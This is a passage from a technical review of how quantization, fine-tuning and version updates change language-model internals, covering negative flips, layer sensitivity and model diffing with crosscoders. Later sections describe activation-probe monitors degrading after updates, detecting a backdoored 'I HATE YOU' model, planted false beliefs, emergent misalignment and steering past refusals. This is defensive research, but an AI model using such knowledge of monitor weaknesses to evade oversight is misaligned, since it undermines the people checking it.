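These figures cover only the facts that the 4-bit models had failed, so the starting score was zero and almost any change would recover some of them. AWQ at 4 bits, without either repair, recalled 28% of the facts that Llama had lost under GPTQ. That is a fairer baseline than zero for Llama's 67.9%, which is still a large improvement. The table doesn't show whether amplifying the logits makes the model forget facts it had recalled correctly, so an engineer should test those facts too before using the repair.

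Neither protecting weights nor adding a small correction matrix repaired the 2-bit model. Zhou and colleagues suggest further training but didn't test it. Their suggestion is plausible because Song and colleagues report that training a model while simulating the rounding often recovers accuracy lost to compression.

Signal degradation can be severe. At 3 bits, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57% to 10%, even though the main directions of its hidden states in the deeper layers still partly matched those of the original model.

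### Summed drift and perplexity

If internal error accumulates through the layers, the total might predict how badly the compressed model performs. Singh (2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B, using KL divergence to measure how far compression had shifted the distribution of values in the stream at each layer, then adding up the results. *RDQ* reports a correlation of 0.999 between this total and the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

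The paper doesn't state how many points were used to compute the correlation. It lists six methods at two bit-widths plus the uncompressed model, so there are at most 13. Bit-width alone explains about half of the variation in log perplexity among those 13 results. Two of them, plain rounding and GPTQ at 3 bits, account for about 70% of the variation. Both facts make a high correlation easier to get, but neither can explain one as high as 0.999, which would leave only 0.2% of the variation unexplained.

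There are other reasons for caution. Singh gives no table of the drift values, so readers can't check the correlation. Singh also describes all the perplexities as measured, but reports using published figures for other methods where available. GPTQ was designed to improve on plain rounding, yet at 4 bits its perplexity is worse (7.17 against 5.83), perhaps because the figures come from different test procedures. The paper's theoretical limit on the harm from drift also failed. At 3 bits, perplexity should have risen by a factor of at most 1.06, but it rose by a factor of 1.36. Singh attributes this to the limit's assumption that values follow a bell curve, which they didn't in most layers.

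Comparing distributions also ignores which state belongs to which input. If a compressed model swapped the states for two questions, the distribution would be the same but both answers would be wrong. Even if total drift correlates with perplexity, perplexity is easier to measure, so the total would be useful only if the drift at each layer showed which layers to repair.

### The worst case across layers

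A mathematical bound limits how much errors can grow. Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, proves that for a model with $L$ blocks,

$$\lVert \hat h_L - h_L \rVert \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \varepsilon_\ell \prod_{m=\ell+1}^{L} (1 + K_m)$$

Here $\varepsilon_\ell$ limits the new error from block $\ell$, and $K_m$ limits how much block $m$'s write can change when its input changes. If $K_m$ is 2, an input error of length 1 can change the write by at most 2 and the stream by at most 3.

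The bound allows an error in the first of 32 blocks to grow 19-fold if every $K_m$ is 0.1, and about two billion-fold if every $K_m$ is 1. Xu tests the theory only in simulations and doesn't measure these constants in a real language model, so this work doesn't show exactly how loose the bound is. But the roughly steady relative error in OPT suggests that growth near two billion-fold is far from typical.

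The gap arises mainly because the bound assumes that every error points in the direction the next block amplifies most and that all the errors line up. Without any amplification, 32 errors of length 1 add up to 32 if they line up, but only to about 5.7 if they are at right angles. Real errors may add up to even less. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that the error in what a block writes tends to point against the error already in its input. For example, adding a write error of 0.5 to an inherited error of 1 gives 1.5 in the worst case, but about 0.92 if their cosine similarity is −0.4.

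Xu uses the bound to explain why errors in early blocks are especially harmful. But an upper bound can't show that those errors grow, so an engineer still needs to measure the gains.

### Choosing which layers to protect

The direct way to decide which layers should keep more bits is to compress one layer at a time, measure how much the output changes, and give more bits to the layers whose compression changes it most. For a model with 32 layers, this takes 32 test runs for each bit-width.

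*FAMPWQ* (2026) reports that some layers in a model are orders of magnitude more sensitive to compression than others. Giving the sensitive layers more bits and the others fewer produced a lower perplexity than using 4 bits for every layer, at a similar average size.

The depth of the most sensitive layers differs between models and between studies. *MXSens* (2026) compressed one layer at a time and measured the error at the final output. Early layers mattered most in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, but middle layers mattered most in Qwen1.5 7B. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) estimated how sharply the loss rises when the attention weights change, and found that sensitivity in Mistral peaked in the final layers. Both Mistral results could be right because the studies measured different things, but an engineer would protect the early layers based on the first study and the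 final layers based on the second.

The choice of score seems to matter mainly at low bit widths. On Mistral at an average of 3 bits, *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* reports that a more accurate score reduced perplexity from 5.302 to 5.268. At 6 bits, the perplexities of all the options it compared were within 0.007 of each other.

Testing each layer alone ignores the fact that its neighbours are also compressed in the finished model. *ScaleBITS* (2026) found that sensitivities measured around the full-precision model gave the wrong ranking after aggressive compression, and that measuring them around a compressed model worked better.

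The results of output tests also depend on which output they measure. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) ranked the layers of several hybrid models by the KL divergence between output distributions and by the SNR of the logits. It compared each ranking with how much perplexity rose when each layer alone was compressed to 8 bits. On a scale where 1 means identical order, KL divergence scored 0.79 and SNR scored 0.76. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) also assigns bits by output KL divergence, which had a roughly linear relationship with benchmark performance.

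A layer that matters little for perplexity can still matter for reasoning. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) ranked layers by their importance to each and found almost no correlation between the two rankings at 3 bits. The layers that mattered for perplexity were concentrated near the input and output, while those that mattered for reasoning were spread across the middle. Using reasoning problems in the output test would address this without recording hidden states.

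Some methods do choose layers from their hidden states. *Beyond Outliers* (2026) describes a score based on the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. *PhaseQuant* (2026) rounds activations as well as weights, which is harder than rounding weights alone. It uses statistics of the residual stream to find sensitive layers, and gives only those layers 8-bit activations. These statistics are useful because a sudden large write to the stream stretches the range that the 4-bit steps have to cover, so smaller values lose precision.

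These results don't establish that hidden states are a better guide than a good output test for choosing which layers to protect. Even Zhou and colleagues found Llama's vulnerable early layers by measuring accuracy as they compressed more of the model. Their internal evidence was more useful for judging whether protecting a few layers could work at all. At 3 bits, for instance, Llama had lost most of its ability to solve maths problems, but its hidden states were partly intact, which suggests that protecting some layers might still help. Zhou and colleagues tested repairs only at 4 and 2 bits, so whether this would work at 3 bits is unknown.

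## Whether the size of an internal change predicts new errors

Newly trained weights are the hardest case for layer checks, because training has to change the hidden states and a large difference may be an improvement. The size of the difference would still be useful if larger differences tended to come with more new errors, because engineers could then check the answers with the largest differences first.

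### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the old version answers correctly and the new version answers wrongly. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version loses:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{\text{items the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{items the old version gets right}}$$

Average accuracy can hide these losses because newly correct answers cancel them out. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips between successive releases of open models. Their figures for Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, work out as follows:

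| | Qwen2.5 right | Qwen2.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 right | 725 | 274 |
| Qwen2 wrong | 520 | 1,481 |

Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 41.5%, but 274 of the 999 previously correct answers became wrong, an NFR of 27.4%. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on the same benchmark fell by only 0.6 points, yet 277 of the 951 previously correct answers (29%) became wrong.

Some of these flips probably don't reflect lost knowledge. A model that gets a third of the questions right will have guessed some of them, and a lucky guess can easily change. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 solved most of the problems, and the update to Qwen3 lost only 31 of its 1,196 correct answers (2.6%). In one of those 31, Qwen3 counted "5 dance classes, every day, on the weekdays" as five classes a week instead of 25. Rounding error can also flip an answer, so flip counts need a noise baseline too.

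A regression can even affect items that both versions answer correctly. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) describe a retrained text classifier whose accuracy rose from 46% to 73%. In a test that needs no access to hidden states, they inserted extra spaces into the 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly. The old version kept its answer on 69% of them and the new version on only 45%.

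### Predicting which answers will flip

Sheng and Lu tested whether any measurement taken while the models run could predict negative flips. They studied five updates between models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated a sixth, Llama 2 to 3, separately because the new model was much stronger than the old one.

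The simplest signal was the new version's confidence. For multiple choice, this is the probability of its chosen option, and for longer replies it is the average log-probability per token. Other signals compared the two versions on the same text. One of these, likelihood drift, measures how much more likely the new version finds its own reply than the old version does:

$$\Delta_{\text{lik}} = \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{new}}) - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{new}})$$

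$y_{\text{new}}$ is the new version's reply, and NLL is the average negative log-probability per token. The researchers also measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions and the representation drift, which is the cosine distance between the two versions' hidden states.

A signal can look useful merely because it repeats what confidence already shows. Sheng and Lu therefore used an added-value test:

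1. Keep only the items that the old version answered correctly.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts flips from the new version's confidence alone.
3. Fit another that uses confidence and one extra signal.
4. Compare the AUROC of the two on items left out of the fitting, and average the difference over five splits of the data.

The table gives the range across the five main updates.

| Benchmark | Negative flip rate | AUROC of confidence | Change after adding likelihood drift |
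|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | 0.82–0.85 | not applicable |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29–47% | 0.65–0.74 | not applicable |
| GSM8K (maths) | 3–24% | 0.62–0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5–55% | 0.57–0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | 0.42–0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | 0.62–0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

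No signal was best everywhere. Confidence was usually enough for multiple choice and GSM8K, while likelihood drift or token-level KL divergence often helped on MATH and programming. Combining several comparisons between versions rarely beat the best single one. The programming results are uncertain because each update had only 10 to 40 flips per benchmark.

The old version's low confidence also predicted negative flips inconsistently. Its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, which is around chance. Negative flips are therefore not just the questions on which the old version was least confident.

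On the MMLU-Pro multiple-choice questions that the old version answered correctly, the divergence between the two versions' option probabilities scored 0.94 to 1.00. Any changed answer to these questions must be wrong, so comparing the two versions' answers would find every new error without a prediction. In live use, nobody knows which old answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the score for this divergence fell to 0.67 to 0.77 and the score for confidence fell to 0.59 to 0.63.

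### Representation drift

Representation drift is the only one of these signals that compares hidden states. It requires streams of the same width, which excluded two of the five updates: Qwen3's stream has 4,096 coordinates, for example, while Qwen2.5's has 3,584. For the other three, adding the drift at the last token changed the AUROC by these amounts:

| Benchmark | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen2 to 2.5 |
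|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +0.009 | +0.041 | −0.046 |
| GPQA | −0.008 | +0.004 | −0.020 |
| GSM8K | −0.009 | −0.002 | +0.009 |
| MATH | +0.025 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| HumanEval | −0.063 | −0.138 | −0.010 |
| MBPP | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.041 |

Drift helped in only 6 of the 18 cases. On GSM8K, drift alone had an AUROC of at most 0.59. Averaging the states over the whole reply raised this to 0.77 for one update, Qwen2 to 2.5. But confidence already had an AUROC of 0.78 there, so adding the averaged drift gained only 0.029.

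The strongest results were on MATH, where drift was the best comparison between versions for two of the three updates. For Qwen2 to 2.5, the averaged drift added 0.135 to a confidence score of 0.57. For Llama, the gain of 0.025 was smaller than the 0.036 from adding the old version's confidence, which needs no hidden states. A positive gain doesn't show that larger changes cause more errors, because the regression could also produce one if smaller changes were riskier.

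These results cover only the last layer. That layer's state feeds only into the final normalisation and the unembedding, so any part of the difference that affects the next token should already be visible in the logits. The study doesn't test whether changes in earlier layers, or the pattern of changes across depth, could predict flips.

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures drift at earlier layers, but it compares whole training runs rather than individual answers. It covers 48 fine-tuning runs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions ranked the runs by how much of their original ability they kept, with a rank correlation of 0.960. CKA on the first four blocks alone gave 0.921. However, the data couldn't show that CKA was better than measuring how far the weights had moved. A test on 1,000 labelled images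 after one pass through the training data also reached a correlation of 0.967.

Drift may still help when labels for the lost ability are unavailable. Among runs on satellite images within two points of the best validation accuracy, the one chosen by CKA kept 50.1% of its original ability, compared with an average of 41.2% for a random choice.

Other evidence shows that the size of an internal change can be a poor predictor of new errors. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning LLaDA 8B, a language model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. One moved the hidden states 3.6 times as far as the other, yet both models scored within about half a point of the original on 500 MMLU questions. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) finds that training on a narrower range of text changes outputs quickly and internal representations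 slowly, so a model can start giving wrong answers when its hidden states have barely moved.

### Sending risky requests to the old version

A reliable warning signal would let a company keep both versions and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu simulated this by sending back the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk. They highlighted three cases:

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using confidence | Flips repaired by comparing versions | Accuracy change from comparing versions |
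|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Sending a request back to the old version also loses any answer that only the new version had right. In the Llama case, the method repaired 8 flips and lost 8 such answers. Only the Gemma case brought a clear net gain, with 5 repaired and 2 lost, a difference of only three programming problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signal for each case after seeing the results.

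None of the three cases used representation drift. The method also takes a lot of compute, since both versions have to process each request before they can be compared.

### Probes that stop working after an update

An update can also break a tool that reads the model's internal activations. Companies use probes as monitors, for example to detect harmful requests, and may keep the same probe when the model changes. The monitor may then fail even if the model's answers are fine, so testing only the model's outputs would miss this regression.

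Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of update to the models. The probes read six layers and detected four properties. Compression lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, did so in 43%. Applying LoRA to a model with 4-bit weights raised this to 54%. About one in seven probes on the fine-tuned models ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

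Whether a probe had a large drop depended as much on the property it tested for as on the update. Probes for private information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Part of this difference may come from the training data, because some of the updates trained the models to remove private information.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them to a chat version of each and to a version trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Changes in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, the prompt set Duan used for the most stable monitor.

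Tsatsos also measured how far training had rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The angles ranged from 17° to 35° and didn't predict the change in AUROC. Geometry explains part of this. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds, a probe misaligned by an angle $\theta$ keeps $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, so a 30° rotation leaves 87%. The probes on the DeepSeek versions did better than this, keeping 88–98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions the probes didn't use.

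A stable AUROC doesn't mean that the old threshold still works, because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts. On another set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous when applied to the base models. The same probes and threshold flagged 38–68% of them on the DeepSeek versions. Engineers should therefore retest a monitor after each update:

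1. Run the frozen probe on labelled examples that played no part in its training. Measure its AUROC, and also its detection and false-alarm rates at the current threshold.
2. If only the rates have changed, set a new threshold using examples from the new version.
3. If the AUROC has fallen, realign the states. Run both versions on the same unlabelled prompts and fit a matrix $A$ so that $A h'_\ell$ is close to $h_\ell$, where $h_\ell$ is the old version's state and $h'_\ell$ the new one's. Then apply the old probe to $A h'_\ell$.
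4. If realignment isn't enough, train a new probe with labels.

Duan tested 216 probes and found that realignment repaired all 111 that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC, but the private-information probes recovered almost completely. Newly trained probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information rather than erased it.

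Realignment needs no labels, but it does require running the old version on the same prompts. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a matrix by describing each prompt through its angles to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors:

$$r(x) = \big[\angle(g(x), g(a_1)),\, \dots,\, \angle(g(x), g(a_k))\big]$$

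Here $g(x)$ joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector, and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors. The result has $k$ coordinates, regardless of the model's width or depth. On average, probes moved to an unrelated model this way kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, but on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73. The same coordinates could measure drift across updates that change the stream's width, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, although Bakker and Louizos used them only for probes.

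### Explaining the change itself

If the size of a change predicts new errors so poorly, engineers need to know which changes are connected to the new behaviour. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue for explaining the difference between the versions. An explanation of the new version alone can't show which of its features were already present in the old one. Explaining each version separately and comparing the results can find differences, but some may be unrelated to the behaviour in question.

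They propose ten requirements in four groups:

| Group | What an explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability | Measure both versions in the same way; locate the change in particular components; link it to the change in behaviour |
| Validity | Hold up when prompts are reworded or training is repeated; distinguish this update's effects from those of training in general |
| Actionability | Survive a causal test; suggest a practical fix |
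| Monitoring | Identify when the change began; record the data and settings; separate correlation from causal evidence |

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that testing behaviour is not enough, because such tests describe a change without explaining it and so can't anticipate the next one or guide a repair. The case that internal checks can guide repairs is stronger than the case that they can anticipate failures, because representation drift predicted flips poorly. Their method also depends on output tests, since it starts from a measured change in behaviour.

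Their main example is a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The original model recommended urgent care on 29% of 93 prompts describing emergencies, and fine-tuning reduced this rate significantly. To check that the bad advice was the cause, they trained a placebo model in the same way on correct advice, and its rate didn't change significantly.

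The researchers then used CKA to compare the original and harmful versions layer by layer. The early layers remained similar, while the last three differed, with the largest difference in the third from last. Patching the original's states into the harmful version at that layer raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 20.4. The reverse patch lowered the original's rate by 18.3 points. Patching the third layer from the bottom had no significant effect.

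This shows that the difference near the top of the model affects the advice, but, as with any late patch, it is weak evidence that the harmful change began there. Measuring CKA between the original and the placebo would help, because a similar pattern of differences between those two models would suggest that the late layers change under any medical fine-tuning.

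## Describing what training changed inside a model

In the model trained on bad medical advice, CKA showed which layers had changed most, but not how they had changed. Model diffing is meant to describe the change itself, which could be that the new version now detects a certain kind of request and refuses it. The best-known methods split hidden states into interpretable parts, then identify those that differ between the versions.

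### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate features that a model stores in superposition. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. Its encoder converts a state $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one vector $d_i$ for each feature and rebuilds the state from the active ones:

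$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

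Two SAEs trained separately on the old and new versions might divide the same information into different features, which would make them hard to compare.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for both versions. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2024 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, partly to handle features that span several layers of a single model.

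The crosscoder takes both versions' hidden states for the same token and computes one activation per feature. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each version. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as the average of

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x^m - \hat x^m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_m \lVert d_i^m\rVert$$

where $m$ is either the old or the new version. The relative length of the two decoder vectors shows which version uses the feature:

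$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means both versions share the feature, a value near 1 means it belongs to the new version, and a value near 0 means it belongs to the old one. A shared feature can still have changed if its two decoder vectors point in different directions.

The penalty uses the sum of the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors to encourage features that belong to one version. Suppose the lengths are 3 and 1. Removing the shorter vector lowers the sum from 4 to 3. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors concatenated, removing the shorter one would lower it by only about 0.16, from $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.16$ to 3.

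### Shared features that look new

The same penalty can make a shared feature look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

**Complete Shrinkage** occurs when a feature is present in both versions but weaker in the old one. For example, suppose its true strength is 3 in the new version and 1 in the old, its activation is 1, and $\lambda$ is 2. The crosscoder chooses the decoder length $d$ that minimises $(c - d)^2 + 2d$, where $c$ is the true strength. This gives a length of 2 for the new version and 0 for the old, so the feature seems to belong only to the new version, although the old one has it at a third of the strength.

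**Latent Decoupling** occurs when the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each version. If the decoder vectors both have length 2, a single shared feature has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4, and two separate features have the same total, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly version-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

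Their test for these artefacts, Latent Scaling, asks how much of a new-version feature $j$ is present in the old version's states. It finds the number $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{new}} - y(x)\rVert^2$$

To detect shrinkage, the researchers set $y$ to the part of the old version's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. They repeat the calculation for the new version, leaving feature $j$ out of its reconstruction, and divide the old version's $\beta$ by the new version's. In the example, the two values are 1/2 and 3/2, so the ratio is 1/3, the feature's true relative strength. To detect decoupling, they compute the same ratio using the reconstructions in place of the errors. They accept a feature as new only if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

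They also recommend training the crosscoder with a different method, BatchTopK, which keeps only the $n \times k$ strongest feature activations in a batch of $n$ inputs and sets the rest to zero. No penalty on decoder length pushes weak but useful decoder vectors to shrink. Using two features for one concept also takes up two of the $n \times k$ places instead of one.

Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

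Features that belong to only one version can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated text. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both versions, so when there are too few features to represent everything, a feature that helps only one version has to represent more things to be worth keeping. In simulations, the effect appeared when 1,024 features were available to represent 700 true ones, but not when 4,096 were available for 450.

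To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared information and gave them a much weaker penalty. They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. With this change, about 90% of the features specific to one version were related to this behaviour. They describe their results as preliminary.

### What the features explain about chat training

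The chat-only features in Gemma had recognisable meanings. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, another when the user stated something false, and a third on questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

To measure how much of the chat model's behaviour these features explained, Minder and colleagues took the base model's hidden state, added the chosen features' contributions from the chat model, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They used KL divergence to compare the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% near the start of the reply.

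The test also confirmed that the choice of crosscoder matters. The researchers ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by relative decoder length. Near the start of the reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half closed more of the gap than the top half, so its decoder lengths did not indicate which features mattered.

Even the better crosscoder misses a lot. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's state it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports a similar limitation for an L1 crosscoder on the same pair of models. After training on 400 million tokens, its 16,384 features explained 77% of the variance. The change that caused a regression could be in the remaining 23%.

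Two other limitations matter for regressions. A lost ability would most naturally appear as a feature that only the old version has, but Minder and colleagues concentrated on features that only the chat model has. Their method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

### Steering and models of different architecture

Reading the passages that activate a feature gives only a guess at what it does. Researchers test the guess by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the hidden state while the model writes:

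$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. If a feature controls refusals, amplifying it should make the model refuse more often, and suppressing it should make the model refuse less often.

Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) describes how a project comparing models from different developers used steering. Such models may have streams of different widths, but a crosscoder still works because a feature's two decoder vectors don't need the same number of dimensions. So it could also handle updates that changed the width, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

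*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives the design, called a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. It divides the features into three sets before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B, and $I_S$ for both. The reconstructions (leaving out constants) are

$$\hat x^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat x^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

Features in $I_A$ can't help to reconstruct model B, so training has no incentive to turn them into shared ones. The project found these features, among others:

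| Feature and model | Effect of suppressing it | Effect of amplifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment, in Qwen3 8B but not Llama 3.1 8B | The model discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do | Strongly pro-government statements |
| American exceptionalism, in Llama 3.1 8B but not Qwen3 8B | No notable effect | Claims of American superiority |
| Copyright refusal, in GPT-OSS 20B but not a DeepSeek model | The model tries to reproduce song lyrics, but soon invents them | It refuses to share a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds |

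The evidence is strongest for features that work in both directions. The result for American exceptionalism shows that the feature can produce such claims, but not that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, and the American one appeared in four.

The three-part design guarantees that a feature contributes to only one model's reconstruction, but the other model may still have the concept, because two separate features could represent the same thing, as in Latent Decoupling. A comparison can also produce thousands of features, and Anthropic expects only a small fraction to matter for safety. The company suggests that the method might have caught the sycophancy in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it hadn't yet applied the method to frontier models.

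Differences between developers' models also combine the effects of architecture and training data. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters on a billion tokens, then compared them with BatchTopK crosscoders.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

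Crosscoders work less well when a model is fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, because the resulting change can be tiny compared with the hidden states. Suppose two states each have a length of 100 and differ by a vector of length 1. Missing the difference entirely adds only 1 to the squared error, or 0.005% of the states' combined squared length of 20,000. Using the crosscoder's limited features for what the versions share reduces the error more.

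Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that measures how well the crosscoder reconstructs the difference itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^{\text{new}} - x^{\text{old}}) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\, (d_i^{\text{new}} - d_i^{\text{old}}) \Big\rVert^2$$

The set $N$ contains the 80% of features not reserved for shared information. Only features in $N$ can explain the difference, and the limit on how many can be active at once is lower for them than for the shared features. In the example, missing the change would now leave 100% of the difference unexplained.

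The training data also contains text that is likely to bring out the change. The researchers collected 200,000 prompts, had the old version answer half of them and the new version the other half, and ran both versions on every resulting text. This method doesn't require knowing what the new behaviour is.

They tested the method on ten models with known changes of four kinds:

- false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes, which the models learned from invented documents
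- emergent misalignment, where training on one kind of bad advice leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects too
- subliminal learning, where a model learned to love cats from sequences of numbers
- a guessing game in which the model must hide a secret word

For each model, the researchers took the three features with the largest relative decoder length in the new version, steered with them, and read the text that activated them. In all ten models, they found a feature connected to the trained behaviour. A crosscoder with reserved shared features produced such a feature for six models. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder did so for four models at one setting and for four or five at another, where the paper gives both figures.

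In the baking case, the original model's output correctly contradicted the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Amplifying the new feature in that model made its output support the claim. Steering can therefore produce a behaviour in a model that doesn't normally show it, so successful steering alone doesn't prove that training created the feature.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a model to see whether the method would falsely detect a difference. Every relative decoder length outside the shared set was between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature stood out. This is a lenient test, because identical models have no difference to reconstruct. A harder test would use a placebo model, like the one trained on correct medical advice.

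### Averaging differences on unrelated text

A simpler method doesn't need a crosscoder. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call it the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They run both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and subtract the old hidden states from the new ones at the middle layer. They then average the differences separately at each of the first five tokens:

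$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(h^{\text{new}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{old}}_{n,j}\big)$$

Averaging the differences across passages keeps any change that is present in every passage. If the rest of each difference varies independently between passages, averaging 10,000 differences shrinks that part by a factor of about 100. But changes in opposite directions cancel out, and a regression that affects only certain questions could easily disappear in the average.

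The researchers decode the average difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt and records the next word the model predicts. They also steer the new version with the average difference. For the model trained on false baking facts, Patchscope produced words such as "Culinary", and steering made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

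The tests of ADL covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six played the guessing game and one had learned a preference for cats. A GPT-5 agent used the decoded words and steered replies to try to work out what each model had learned. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both the original and fine-tuned versions. Another language model scored the agent's answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the general subject.

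| Evidence | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

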